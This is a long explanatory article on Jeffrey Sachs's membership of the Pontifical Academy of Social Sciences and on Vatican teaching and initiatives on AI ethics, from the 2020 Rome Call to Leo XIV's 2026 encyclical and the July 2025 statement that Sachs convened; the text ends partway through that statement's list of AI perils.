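# Jeffrey Sachs and the Vatican on the ethics of artificial intelligence

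## Sachs's role at the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences

Jeffrey Sachs is an American development economist who teaches at Columbia University and heads the Sustainable Development Solutions Network (SDSN), a group of universities and research institutes that works under United Nations auspices. Since October 2021 he has also been a member of the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, a body of scholars that studies social questions for the Vatican. A meeting he convened there in July 2025 produced a statement on cooperation among nations that included a passage on artificial intelligence. The Vatican's academies had been holding meetings on AI since 2016, and a separate body, the Pontifical Academy for Life, had launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary statement of principles, in 2020. Pope Leo XIV added an encyclical, a formal papal teaching letter, in May 2026.

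Sachs, born in Detroit in 1954, earned all his degrees at Harvard and taught there for over twenty years before moving to Columbia, where he ran the Earth Institute from 2002 to 2016. The Catholic news site Crux, in *Economist Jeffrey Sachs says he is honored to be appointed* (2021), reported that he had advised three UN secretaries-general and, for three decades, the Vatican. His Vatican work involved two encyclicals, John Paul II's *Centesimus Annus* (1991) and Francis's *Laudato Si'* (2015), though he is not Catholic. Many people still associate him with "shock therapy", his plan for moving Poland and Russia quickly to a market economy after communism.

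### What the Academy is and what its statements are worth

John Paul II founded the Academy in January 1994 to promote the social, economic, political and legal sciences, and so to give the Church material "which she can use in the study and development of her social doctrine". Members of the older Pontifical Academy of Sciences come from mathematics and the experimental sciences, according to EWTN's *Pontifical Academy of Science*. The two academies share a chancellor and a villa in the Vatican gardens and often hold joint meetings, so press reports sometimes confuse them.

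The Academy of Social Sciences has between 20 and 40 ordinary members. When a seat opens, at least two members propose a candidate to the president. The members then rank the candidates by secret ballot, and the pope makes the appointment. Terms last ten years and the pope can renew them, but ordinary members step down at 80. Sachs's present term runs to October 2031, and a second could last only until he turns 80 in November 2034.

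In the Catholic Church, the power to teach belongs to the magisterium, the teaching office of the pope and the bishops. Scholars supply it with evidence and argument, but membership in the academy does not give them the power to teach. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, Leo XIV (2026) explains that Scripture provides the standards of justice, while philosophy and the social sciences help the Church apply them to complicated situations. Following Francis, he adds that on many specific questions the Church claims no definitive opinion and wants a serious debate among experts.

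An Academy statement is a contribution to that debate. A pope may take up its argument in an encyclical, which then has the authority of papal teaching, or he may ignore it. The academies' publications can be far from doctrine. *Robotics, AI, and Humanity* (von Braun, Archer and colleagues, 2021), the book from their 2019 conference on robots, offers no common position on whether a robot could be conscious. Most of its contributors deny that robots can be persons, but some ask whether robots might one day have a kind of "electronic citizenship".

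### The principles the Academy works with

Catholic social teaching is the Church's moral teaching on economic and political life. It is usually dated to *Rerum Novarum* (1891), in which Leo XIII responded to the conflict between capital and labour by defending fair wages, workers' associations and a right to private property that comes with social duties. Later popes extended it to the world economy, development and the environment. Leo XIV says it is neither a set of technical solutions nor a rival economic model. Economists are useful to the Vatican because popes state principles and leave others to work out policies such as tax rates and patent law.

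The *common good* is the set of social conditions that allow people, as groups and as individuals, to flourish. For example, no household in a city can secure clean air alone, and each one has it only if its neighbours do too. Leo XIV takes the definition from the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of bishops that met in the 1960s, and adds that the common good is more than the sum of private benefits, because it includes something that comes from people's dependence on one another.

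The *universal destination of goods* is the principle that the earth's goods exist for everyone. Private property remains a right, but a subordinate one. For instance, a company may own the patent on a medicine and still have a duty not to let its ownership keep the drug from poor patients. Leo XIV now applies the principle to patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data. He writes that keeping these in a few hands, without adequate sharing and access, contradicts the principle. This is probably the Church's most demanding idea about technology for an economist, because it makes the ownership of AI a moral question as well as a legal one.

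*Subsidiarity* is the principle that each decision should be made at the level closest to the people concerned where it can be made effectively. A town that can run its own school should run it, and the national government should help without taking over. Pius XI set out the principle systematically in 1931, in an encyclical that criticised both unlimited competition and collectivism. It is usually invoked against an overbearing state, but Leo XIV applies it to companies. He argues that the highest level in digital life is no longer the state but the large firms that control access, visibility and economic opportunity. He asks for independent checks on them, transparency about algorithms, fair access to data and ways for people to appeal.

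*Solidarity* is the recognition that each person's future depends on everyone else's, and a firm will to act on it. A rich country that helps to pay for flood defences in a poor one is acting in solidarity. Leo XIV wants those who make decisions about AI to consider the effects on all peoples and on future generations, not only the immediate benefit to a few. He also warns against separating solidarity from subsidiarity, because local control would then become a defence of particular interests, and solidarity would become a form of welfare that leaves people with no responsibility of their own.

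### From guest to member

Sachs was a familiar figure in Rome well before his appointment. According to *Pope Francis Names Jeffrey Sachs to Pontifical Academy*, in the National Catholic Register, at least six Vatican conferences on subjects from education to ethics featured him as a speaker in 2019 and 2020. He also took part in the bishops' synod on the Amazon in October 2019 and in "The Economy of Francesco", an online event, in November 2020. Bishop Marcelo Sánchez Sorondo, then the Academy's chancellor, said in February 2020 that Sachs was invited because he brought the Church's teaching into economics "by putting the human person and the common good at the center".

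Pope Francis appointed Sachs to the academy on 25 October 2021. In its notice that day, *Resignations and Appointments* (2021), the Holy See Press Office listed his expertise as sustainable development, economic development and the relief of poverty, and did not mention technology.

The academies had meanwhile held meetings on AI, but the documents of those meetings do not show Sachs taking part. The Academy of Sciences held a workshop on the power and limits of AI on 30 November and 1 December 2016. The twenty signatories of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Final Statement of the Workshop* (2016) included the physicist Stephen Hawking, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, but not Sachs. Five years before Sachs became a member, the signatories already feared that, with AI in the hands of companies, its revenues might no longer reach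 people fairly.

The two academies jointly held the robotics conference of 16–17 May 2019. The resulting book has chapters on work, poverty, farming, finance and war, but none by Sachs, though he may have attended without writing one. Von Braun and colleagues also mention a March 2018 conference on AI and democracy, but only by its title. The evidence is firmer for September 2024, when the Academy of Sciences devoted part of its plenary, its full assembly, to AI. Sachs is not on the list of participants in the programme, *Science for Sustainability and Wellbeing in the Anthropocene* (Pontifical Academy of Sciences, 2024), but this means little because he belongs to the Academy of Social Sciences.

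The Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, of which Sachs is a member, held a conference on artificial intelligence called "Digital Rerum Novarum" on 16–17 October 2025. According to Notre Dame Law School's *Notre Dame Faculty Contribute to Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence at the Vatican*, fifty experts attended and the law school co-sponsored the event. Sachs may have attended, but the Academy's work on AI does not depend on him or on his UN network.

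### The Fraternal Economy programme

Sachs's own work at the Vatican started from economics. In 2023 his network and the two academies began a series of workshops on what they call a fraternal economy, one organised around what people owe one another. SDSN's *Fraternal Economy of Integral and Sustainable Development* lists fraternity, dignity and subsidiarity as its principles and describes a model that includes community alongside the state and the market. Its scope covers corporate governance, finance, trade, digital regulation and emerging technologies.

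The first workshop took place on 2–3 February 2023. A core group planned to meet three times a year over an initial cycle of three years, which would make nine meetings. Its aim was to combine scientific findings, philosophy and theology into something that governments could act on. The fullest account comes from AE4RIA, a research alliance whose work the economist Phoebe Koundouri presented at the workshop. The agenda in AE4RIA's *"Fraternal Economy of Integral and Sustainable Development" workshop* was broad:

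- the part of business and civil society in the shift to clean energy;
- corporate law, and how far investors can press companies to behave well;
- trade and investment treaties, including the settlement of disputes between investors and states;
- public development banks;
- the influence of business on politics and rule-making;
- intellectual property rights;
- digital surveillance, transparency and privacy, along with the regulation of health, education and commerce;
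- the regulation of new biotechnologies.

The items do not mention AI by name, but those on intellectual property and surveillance cover many of the issues in the later argument about AI, since they concern who owns digital knowledge and who may watch whom. The group treated technology as a problem of economic institutions, alongside investment treaties and company law.

The February 2023 meeting brought together mostly policymakers, economists and churchmen. Besides Sachs and Koundouri, the participants included Amina Mohammed, the UN's deputy secretary-general; Rebeca Grynspan, the head of its trade and development body; Cardinal Peter Turkson, the academies' chancellor; Stefano Zamagni, the economist who was then president of the Academy; and the head of the energy company Enel's foundation. None of these participants builds AI systems or does research on them, whereas the 2016 workshop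 included some of the best-known people in the field. This probably helps explain why the programme has more to offer on ownership and public institutions than on how the technology behaves.

A second workshop, on *Reform of the Global Financial Architecture*, took place on 26–27 June 2023, according to AE4RIA's notice. In March 2024 the group prepared for the UN's Summit of the Future. AE4RIA's *Fraternal Economy of Integral & Sustainable Development* lists five areas the group considered: science, technology and innovation; development finance; peace and security; young people and future generations; and global governance.

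Sachs led another session in April 2025, before a UN conference on financing for development that opened in Seville at the end of June. The speakers included Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, the former Italian prime minister Paolo Gentiloni, and former finance and economy ministers of Chile and Argentina. The Athena Research Center, in *Fraternal Economy Session on the "UN Finance for Development Summit"* (2025), says the session had an ethical purpose, which was for finance officials, philosophers and the Church to discuss what rich and poor countries owe each other before the bargaining began. AI came up as a tool when Koundouri showed software that uses it to help governments plan for the skills their workforces will need.

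The session of 3 July 2025 moved from finance to religion, taking up "ethical multilateralism", meaning cooperation among nations and religions under a shared ethics of the common good. AE4RIA's report names Sachs as convener and lists among the speakers Cardinal Turkson, Amina Mohammed, Turkey's first lady Emine Erdoğan, and Sister Helen Alford, who had succeeded Zamagni as the Academy's president. The Athena Research Center's *July Meeting at the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences* (2025) puts the meeting on 28 July, but the notice is dated 18 July, so 3 July is almost certainly right.

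The core group initially hoped to produce joint research, academic publications and policy reports, and to work directly with governments. The most relevant product for AI is the final statement of the July 2025 meeting, which Sachs convened. The Australian journal Pearls and Irritations republished the statement, including its passage on AI, as *New ethical multilateralism of the fraternal economy program*. The statement is neither a personal essay by Sachs nor a text of the magisterium.

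### The plenary of April 2026

Sachs took part in the full Academy's meeting on 14–16 April 2026, titled "The Uses of Power: Legitimacy, Democracy, and the Rewriting of the International Order". Joseph Stiglitz, the Nobel laureate in economics, and Martín Guzmán, the former Argentine minister who had spoken at Sachs's session a year earlier, also attended. *Pontifical academy reflects on power, democracy, and a changing world* (2026), in the Sunday Examiner, described scholars and Church leaders who could no longer assume, as many people did in the late twentieth century, that democracy would spread easily.

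In *Message of the Holy Father on the occasion of the Plenary Session*, Pope Leo XIV (2026) discusses the power that comes with technology, though he does not mention AI by name. He begins from the idea that power is a means to the common good, not an end in itself. The legitimacy of authority therefore depends on the wisdom and virtue with which people use it, not on economic or technological strength. He adds that without a moral foundation, democracy can become a tyranny of the majority or "a mask for the dominance of economic and technological elites".

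Leo XIV then applies the same reasoning to relations between states. He warns that democratic participation and peace among nations are at risk when a few actors hold most of the technological, economic and military power. As a remedy, he recalls his predecessors' call for updated international bodies and a universal authority limited by subsidiarity. In his encyclical, dated one month after the plenary, he applies the argument to AI, writing that a handful of actors must not dictate on their own how the world governs data and algorithms.

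Sachs's published lectures include no text of a talk at the plenary. His website's *Lectures and Talks by Date* lists only one entry for April 2026, an address to the Indian business federation FICCI on the 29th. It would be a mistake to read the Pope's message as a summary of what Sachs argued at the plenary, or to attribute the Pope's concern about technological elites to Sachs.

### The dispute over his membership

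Catholic critics objected to the appointment as soon as Francis made it, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. Their main objection concerned Sachs's views on population. In 2011 he wrote that lowering high fertility rates depended on schooling for girls, child survival and access to modern contraceptives, the last of which conflicts with Catholic teaching. When a reporter put the passage to Bishop Sánchez Sorondo in 2020, he replied, "Now he has changed." Sachs told the reporter's news agency that he strongly agreed with Francis's support for "responsible parenthood", by which he meant that mothers and fathers should decide rationally, in their circumstances, about having children. The Church also teaches responsible parenthood, but Sachs did not retract what he had written about contraceptives, and the bishop's claim went further than Sachs's reply.

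Critics of Sachs's position on abortion point to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which he has spent years promoting and which include a target on "reproductive rights". Sachs answered that access to abortion is a choice for each nation and that the goals neither mention nor promote it, the National Catholic Register reported. The target does not use the word "abortion", but his answer does not address his personal view. Crux called his support for contraception, abortion and population control well documented. Leo XIV repeats in his encyclical that abortion is gravely wrong, so Sachs and the Church disagree on this matter.

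The harshest attack came from the Italian Catholic site The Daily Compass. Its article *The Vatican plays Sachs* (2021) called the appointment a scandal and Sachs a "neo-Malthusian fanatic", after Thomas Malthus, the economist who feared that population would outgrow the food supply. It also called his Millennium Villages Project, a $120 million attempt to lift twelve African villages out of poverty, a resounding failure. The article raises a serious question about who is influencing whom. Sánchez Sorondo had said that people like Sachs were invited to get the UN to listen to the Holy See. The Daily Compass believes the influence runs the other way, and cites as proof the Church's adoption of "sustainable development", an idea it traces to a UN commission's 1987 report and that report's anxiety about population. This proof is weak, because a pope can use a term without accepting every assumption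 of the people who popularized it. In his encyclical, Leo XIV writes of sustainability while insisting that human dignity never depends on a person's usefulness.

The Spanish site InfoVaticana later complained that the April 2026 plenary had a progressive slant. Its article, *The Vatican debates the new international order with an academic approach*, cited Sachs, Stiglitz and Guzmán, as well as sessions on migration and climate justice. The three economists do lean left, and a reader may fairly ask who was there to disagree with them. But the site also reports details that fit its case less well, including criticism of the Sustainable Development Goals in the programme and an introductory paper that drew on Hegel to question the hope that shared rules can keep order among states. InfoVaticana also contrasts the meeting with the Pope's teaching, although Leo XIV thanked Sister Helen for choosing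 the theme and wrote in favour of a universal authority.

When he joined, Sachs told Crux that he was "profoundly honored", called the Church's social teachings and two of Francis's encyclicals "great gifts to humanity", and named the Academy's mixture of disciplines and faiths as one of its strengths. John Paul II, who founded the Academy in 1994, opened it to experts of different beliefs who wished to serve the truth, and hoped to "gather all the grains of truth present in the various intellectual and empirical approaches". By that standard, Sachs is eligible even though he is not Catholic and disagrees with the Church about contraception. In appointing him, the pope endorsed his competence but not all his opinions.

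Some objections remain despite the rules. *Pope appoints economist Jeffrey Sachs to pontifical academy* (Aleteia, 2021) quotes a critic, Gennarini, who worried that the Vatican might seem to approve of Sachs's views. He pointed to a background note for an earlier Vatican conference on climate change that listed Sachs as an author, treated the world's population as a problem and had a Vatican emblem at the top. The emblem matters because few readers who see it will know how an academy's paper differs from papal teaching.

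## The Rome Call, the popes and Sachs's connection to them

Like the climate note, the Rome Call for AI Ethics carries the name of a Vatican academy but is not papal teaching. The Pontifical Academy for Life, which deals with bioethics and technology, launched it in Rome on 28 February 2020. The academy signed it with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and Italy's Ministry of Innovation.

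### What signatories promise

The organisers summarise the text in the Rome Call's *The call*. Signatories undertake to ask for AI that serves every person and humanity as a whole, respects human dignity, and does not have greater profit or the gradual replacement of workers as its "sole goal". The commitment spans three areas (ethics, education and rights) and six principles:

- transparency: everyone must be able to understand AI systems;
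- inclusion: systems must not discriminate against anyone, because every human being has equal dignity;
- accountability: someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does, so a hospital whose software wrongly turns a patient away cannot answer that the program decided;
- impartiality: systems must neither follow biases nor create them;
- reliability: people must be able to depend on AI;
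- security and privacy: systems must be secure and respect the privacy of their users.

Signatories "commit to follow and comply with" these principles. The organisers' summary mentions no inspector, deadline or penalty, and several of the principles would be hard to audit. The reliability principle specifies no error rate. The most advanced systems cannot meet the transparency principle if it is taken literally. In 2024 Pope Francis told G7 leaders that programmers find it difficult to understand how their most sophisticated algorithms arrive at results. The word "sole" leaves a company free to pursue profit and replace workers as long as it also has another aim. Signatories take on a public moral commitment, which employees, customers or journalists can cite against them.

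Others join the Rome Call by signing the same text, often at a ceremony. The Holy See's delegation to the United Nations says that the signatories include governments, international organisations, companies and other institutions, and that many more have endorsed the Call (Holy See Mission, 2025). The number of supporters therefore depends on which group is counted.

The Rome Call's first large expansion came on 10 January 2023, when Jewish and Muslim delegations joined at a meeting in the Vatican. In *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Rome Call"*, Francis (2023) greeted Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz and Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah alongside executives of Microsoft and IBM and the FAO's chief economist. He welcomed the group's wish to bring in the other great world religions.

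Religious leaders met in Hiroshima on 9–10 July 2024 to sign the Rome Call. The Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), a press release from the first day, announced that sixteen leaders would sign on the second, after hearing a survivor of the atomic bomb. Paolo Benanti, a priest who teaches the ethics of technology at the Gregorian University in Rome, presented an addendum on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. The addendum describes governance as a continuing process that needs a sustained commitment from everyone involved. The 2020 principles needed a supplement like this because they predate the chatbots that made generative AI familiar.

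The new signatories made it harder to dismiss the principles as a Catholic or corporate project, though they brought no means of enforcing them.

### Algorethics

The term *algorethics*, from "algorithm" and "ethics", recurs at all these meetings. Francis defined it in his 2023 address as "ethical reflection on the use of algorithms" and said that it belonged in the development of technical solutions as well as in public debate. The organisers at Hiroshima expressed the same idea in engineers' language, as ethics "by design". For example, a team practising algorethics while building software to screen loan applications would ask before release whether past lending data are unfair to some applicants, instead of waiting for complaints.

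Francis sometimes spoke of the term "algor-ethics" as his own. In his 2024 speech to the G7 he referred to the ethical moderation of algorithms "that I call 'algor-ethics'", and in the notes he cited two earlier addresses, one to a congress on protecting children online in November 2019 and one to the Academy for Life on the day of the first Rome Call signing. He was therefore using the term at least three months before the Call. Benanti had already used the Italian word, *algoretica*, in the title of a 2018 book.

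### Is a voluntary promise enough?

An obvious objection to the Call is that companies that build and sell AI helped launch the standard for judging them, and risk only their reputations if they break it. They also benefit from being publicly associated with the pope. Senior figures from Microsoft, IBM and Cisco spoke at Hiroshima, where IBM's head of research said that "delivering on our commitments is of paramount importance" but did not explain how outsiders could check whether IBM had delivered.

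The Academy for Life still works closely with business. In May 2026 it held a conference on AI and human dignity with the consultancy Deloitte, where the Academy's president said that the Call "finds very strong confirmation today". According to the Rome Call's *Archbishop Pegoraro* (2026), he was speaking about the current debate over work, governance and the protection of vulnerable people. The debate has probably moved towards the Call's concerns, but this does not show that any signatory has changed a product.

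The economist Daron Acemoglu has made a similar complaint about Leo XIV's encyclical. In *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI* (2026), he welcomed the Pope's intervention but called for policies beyond moral exhortation, including antitrust enforcement, rules for autonomous weapons and public investment in AI that adds to what people can do. If that criticism applies to the encyclical, it applies even more to the Call, which is a voluntary pledge.

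Defenders of the Call present it as a first step that helps lawmakers, not as a substitute for law. The Holy See Mission told the UN in May 2025 that the international community has a responsibility to regulate AI, and that regulation needs to be based on common ethical principles. Amandeep Singh Gill, then the UN secretary-general's envoy on technology, took a similar view at Hiroshima when he connected the Call to the UN's own work on global AI governance. Francis also had a practical reason for including the companies. He called major corporations "key players" in the technology's development.

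This is a reasonable defence of a first step, but only if a second step follows. More than six years after the first signing, Leo XIV told a Vatican meeting that the principles are largely known already but the institutions to apply them are missing. Although he was not speaking of the Call in particular, his remark supports much of the critics' case.

### Francis from 2019 to 2025

The popes' own texts on AI go further than the Call. In September 2019 Francis told a Vatican meeting on the common good in the digital age that technological advance could not count as real progress if it made inequality worse. Of his early remarks on the subject, this is the closest to an economist's concerns.

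In January 2023, Pope Francis told the Rome Call signatories that it was unacceptable to entrust a decision about someone's life and future to an algorithm, giving the example of asylum seekers. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, he urged states to adopt a binding international treaty on AI. He had praised the Rome Call pledge in 2023, and he evidently saw no conflict between supporting it and wanting a treaty.

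Francis set out his view most fully in his speech of 14 June 2024, *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (Francis, 2024). He based his argument on a distinction between choosing and deciding. A machine can choose among several possibilities, using fixed criteria or statistical inference. A human being can also decide, which calls for practical wisdom about what is at stake. His example was software that helps judges rule on whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. It uses categories such as the type of offence, ethnic origin, education and credit rating to predict whether the prisoner will reoffend. The categories can introduce prejudice, and people can change in ways that their past records do not show. If the judge simply follows the score, the program's choice replaces the judge's decision.

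Francis then asked for an eventual ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision. "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being," he said. He also argued that no technology is neutral, because each one arranges power so that some people can do things and others cannot. For that reason, he said, politics has to create the conditions in which people can use AI well.

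In the speech, Francis described generative AI as a tool that rearranges existing content and develops no new concepts or analyses. That description no longer fits current systems. His argument about decision-making still holds, because it depends on who should answer for a decision, not on how capable the machine is.

*Antiqua et Nova*, published on 28 January 2025, sets out the Vatican's philosophical view of AI. Two dicasteries (Vatican departments), one for doctrine and one for culture and education, wrote it, and Francis had approved it two weeks earlier (Vatican, 2025). The document says that "intelligence" means different things when applied to machines and to people. In a machine it means performing a function, and researchers judge it by results, as in Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human being's. In a person, intelligence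 is a faculty of the whole human being, with a body, a history, relationships and a desire for truth. The document concludes that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but cannot think.

Better performance alone does not refute this, since the departments already accept that AI can perform well. A critic would have to argue that thinking is nothing more than performing the right functions, and many philosophers of mind hold a view of this kind. Elsewhere in the note, the departments write more cautiously that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment, which is a claim about today's machines that might not be true of later ones.

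### Leo XIV's encyclical

Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The Vatican released it on 25 May. The biggest change was in the authority behind the teaching. The encyclical places AI within the Church's social doctrine, alongside wages and property, whereas a note from two departments explains and advises.

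Leo XIV's chapter on AI, "Technology and dominance", opens with digital power and the "technocratic paradigm". Francis had used that phrase for the habit of treating the world as material for technical control, and in his G7 speech he warned that AI could strengthen the habit by limiting people's view to what numbers can express. Leo's answer to digital power is wider sharing of data and algorithms, and independent checks on the large firms. The Associated Press summed up the encyclical as a call for robust regulation and for developers to put the common good ahead of profit.

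On war, he writes that AI must be "disarmed" and that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must stay under the control of people who are informed, effective and answerable. This requires more than having a person somewhere in the process, because an officer who approves a machine's targets without the time or information to question them would not meet the standard. In July 2026 Nobel laureates meeting at Borgo Laudato Si', a Vatican centre, took up the theme in a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), which they adopted there, carries the laureates' authority, not the Pope's.

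Companies were also present at the encyclical's launch. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) shows Leo greeting Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, at the presentation. The objection to the Rome Call applies less easily here, because Olah attended an event, whereas Microsoft and IBM signed the Rome Call itself.

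### The Vatican's AI commission

On 3 May 2026 Leo approved the Inter-Dicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence to coordinate the Vatican's own work. The Vatican published the decree, *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (2026), on 16 May, the day after he signed the encyclical.

The Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences sits on the Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Its representatives attended the first meeting, on 17 June, with those of the Academy for Life, the Academy of Sciences and four dicasteries, according to *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026), from the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development. That dicastery coordinates the commission for the first year. The Secretariat of State, the Secretariat for the Economy and the office that governs Vatican City are observers, according to another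 of the dicastery's notices, *Pope Leo XIV*.

The commission's members share information about their projects, talk to outside experts and offer a point of reference for the many Church initiatives on AI. As first steps, they discussed mapping existing initiatives and writing guidelines for the use of AI inside the Holy See. The commission has no authority over anyone who builds AI, so it is not the kind of institution Leo went on to ask for in October.

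### The pause and the October address

In September 2026, during a burst of public argument about pausing AI, Wysocki (2026) pointed out in the Jesuit magazine *America* that Pope Leo had been talking about a pause long before.

His fullest later statement came on 30 October, at a meeting that the Academy for Life held with the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Leo XIV (2026) made five points in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*. The first was that the future of AI is not fixed, so people have a responsibility to guide its uses, change them and sometimes refuse them. He said that those who see only a race to win forget the people left behind, and that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control.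 That would be a good reason to slow down, but he did not demand a halt to AI development as a whole in any of the five points.

Leo then said that machines are tools, not persons. Some people now propose giving AI systems rights or legal personality, and he warned that this would hide human responsibility and leave anyone harmed facing "a faceless entity", as translated in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. His remarks address the question of "electronic citizenship" raised in the academies' 2021 robotics book.

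His third point was that nobody may delegate certain decisions. He spoke of a system reducing a person to a data point by entering them in a border-control database or on a list. The English text has "target list" where the Italian has a list of suspects, so English readers will think of war sooner than Italian ones. He encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. His fourth point was that the benefits of AI must reach those most in need and not serve a privileged few.

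The fifth challenge, which the pope thought perhaps the most urgent, is the need for institutions, especially international ones, that can put the known principles into practice. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) quotes his call for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability", so that people can challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies for harm. The Rome Call offers general shared standards but no independent oversight or clear mechanisms of accountability.

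The scientists in the room were worried about a more drastic danger. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI* reported that the computer scientist Stuart Russell said leading developers are trying to build superhuman machines and admit there is a good chance that everyone will die if they succeed. Human extinction was not one of Leo's five points. He came closest to Russell's concern when he spoke of powerful systems beyond adequate control, but most of his address was about people whom AI might harm or leave out even without a catastrophe of that kind.

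### Where Sachs fits in

Sachs has no documented part in any of this, and there is no sign that he signed the Rome Call or helped to write it. The Call's five founding signatories were institutions. Francis did not mention him among the people he greeted by name in January 2023, and he is not among the speakers named in the Vatican's account of Hiroshima or in the reports of the October 2026 meeting. He could still have signed, because the Call has many more signatories and endorsers than those accounts name.

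The Academy for Life launched the Rome Call twenty months before Francis appointed Sachs to a different academy, the Academy of Social Sciences, so his seat there does not connect him to the Rome Call. Both academies now belong to the AI commission, but the published account of its first meeting lists institutions and does not say who represented the Academy of Social Sciences. Sachs's ordinary membership does not by itself make him its representative.

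There is a slightly better case for Sachs's influence through *Laudato Si'*, the 2015 encyclical that formed part of his earlier Vatican work. The popes' thinking about AI draws on this document. Francis set out the technocratic paradigm in it, and he cited that idea nine years later in his speech on AI to the G7. However, there is no evidence that Sachs contributed to those passages, and their subject is closer to theology than to development economics.

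The Rome Call and Sachs's network both used the language of fraternity. Francis told the Rome Call signatories in January 2023 that fraternity was the precondition for technology to serve justice and peace, and Sachs's network opened its first workshop on a fraternal economy about three weeks later. Both probably took the word from Francis's 2020 encyclical *Fratelli Tutti*, whose theme was fraternity, since anyone working with the Vatican in the following years would have picked it up. Both groups also looked to the UN's 2024 Summit of the Future. Sachs's group prepared for it that March, and Gill mentioned it at Hiroshima.

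Sachs praised two of Francis's encyclicals when he joined the Academy, but he seems to have published no comment on what Francis said about AI. He also seems to have published no response to Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* comparable to Acemoglu's, which appeared in print within a month of the encyclical's release.

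## The common-good argument about AI in the July 2025 statement

Sachs's name appears on one text from a Vatican academy that deals with AI, though not as its main subject: the final statement of the July 2025 meeting on ethical multilateralism. The meeting took place on 3 July, according to a notice posted on 7 July by the Athens University of Economics and Business (AUEB, 2025), and the statement followed on 18 July. The copy in Pearls and Irritations credits the Academy but prints Sachs's name and biography at the end. Most readers will know the text from that copy, because the Academy's own page does not come up in searches.

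### Who wrote it

The byline suggests that Sachs wrote the statement, but an editor could have added it because he had convened the meeting. The content is better evidence. It mentions global taxes, debt relief and the Sustainable Development Goals, causes he has promoted for years, and quotes John F. Kennedy, whose peace diplomacy was the subject of a book he wrote in 2013. The religious framing was also familiar to him. His website carries another final statement, *Economic growth versus Integral Human Development* (2020), which presents the Gospel's social teachings and Francis's encyclicals as a framework for "ethical globalization". Sachs, Sánchez Sorondo and colleagues (2022) also edited a book on the morality of development, *Ethics in action for sustainable development*.

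Other passages sound less like him. The text refers to Pope Francis as "of beloved memory" and follows Church teaching in attributing the virtues to the grace of God. Sachs is not Catholic, so either a colleague wrote these lines or he was writing for the group. The text also dates Francis's encyclical *Fratelli Tutti* to 2019, a year too early, which suggests nobody at the Vatican edited it closely.

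The republished copy of the statement does not list signatories. Emine Erdoğan and Amina Mohammed spoke at the meeting, but that did not commit them to the statement's positions, such as weakening the Security Council veto. Sachs probably drafted much of the statement, but it is safer to attribute any particular sentence to the group than to him.

### From many powers to one ethics

The group begins by arguing that Europe and the United States dominated the politics and economics of the rest of the world from about 1700 to 2000, and acquired a habit of power that they have not lost. The rise of China, India and other economies has now spread power among several centres. The group welcomes the prosperity that came with this change, but sees old powers defending their privileges, new ones demanding their place, and nobody taking enough responsibility for the common good.

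The group then warns that "power without virtue leads to despotism" and, among nations, to war and chaos. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who thought that people live well by exercising virtues, which are settled habits of acting and feeling well. People acquire them by practice, becoming just by doing just things. Aristotle judged governments by whom they served, so a king who rules for his own benefit rather than everyone's is a tyrant, even if he holds the same powers as a good king. Good laws therefore help, but they cannot fully make up for rulers' bad character.

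Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, combined the four virtues the Greeks prized most (practical wisdom, justice, courage and moderation) with the Christian virtues of faith, hope and charity. Practical wisdom, the ability to see what a good aim requires in a particular situation, is the most useful of these for thinking about technology. An engineer who knows how to keep teenagers scrolling through an app until two in the morning needs practical wisdom to see that she shouldn't do it.

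The group relies on natural law to argue that people of different religions could agree on what virtue requires. In Aquinas's theory, human beings share a nature and so share certain basic goods, such as staying alive, bringing up children, living in society and knowing the truth. People can recognise these goods by reason, without scripture, so a Hindu or an atheist has the same access to basic morality as a Christian. The group finds the same belief in human unity in several traditions. Jews and Christians hold that God made everyone in his image, Confucians that all men are brothers, Hindus that the world is one family, and Muslims that human beings are God's representatives on earth. The group calls the Golden Rule, that people should treat others as they would want to be treated, the core of natural law.

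The group concludes that if a shared ethics is possible, the world needs one to address its common crises. It applies this conclusion to nuclear weapons, poverty and debt, and then to AI, for which it adopts the Vatican's term "algorethics".

### The benefits and the four perils

The statement has two paragraphs on AI, about 140 words in all. The group first calls AI an enormously powerful set of tools against poverty, hunger and disease. It also hopes AI can help civil society through decentralised platforms, open data, crowdsourcing and software that detects propaganda and deepfakes. This fits the "multilateralism from below" it takes from Francis, who thought activists in different countries could put pressure on governments by supporting one another.

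The group then names four perils:

- the rapid concentration of wealth;
- the rapid concentration of power in a few large technology companies and the state;
- the misuse of AI to oppress citizens, spread propaganda and deepfakes, cause digital addiction and destroy privacy;
- the replacement of human responsibility by artificial systems, as with autonomous weapons.

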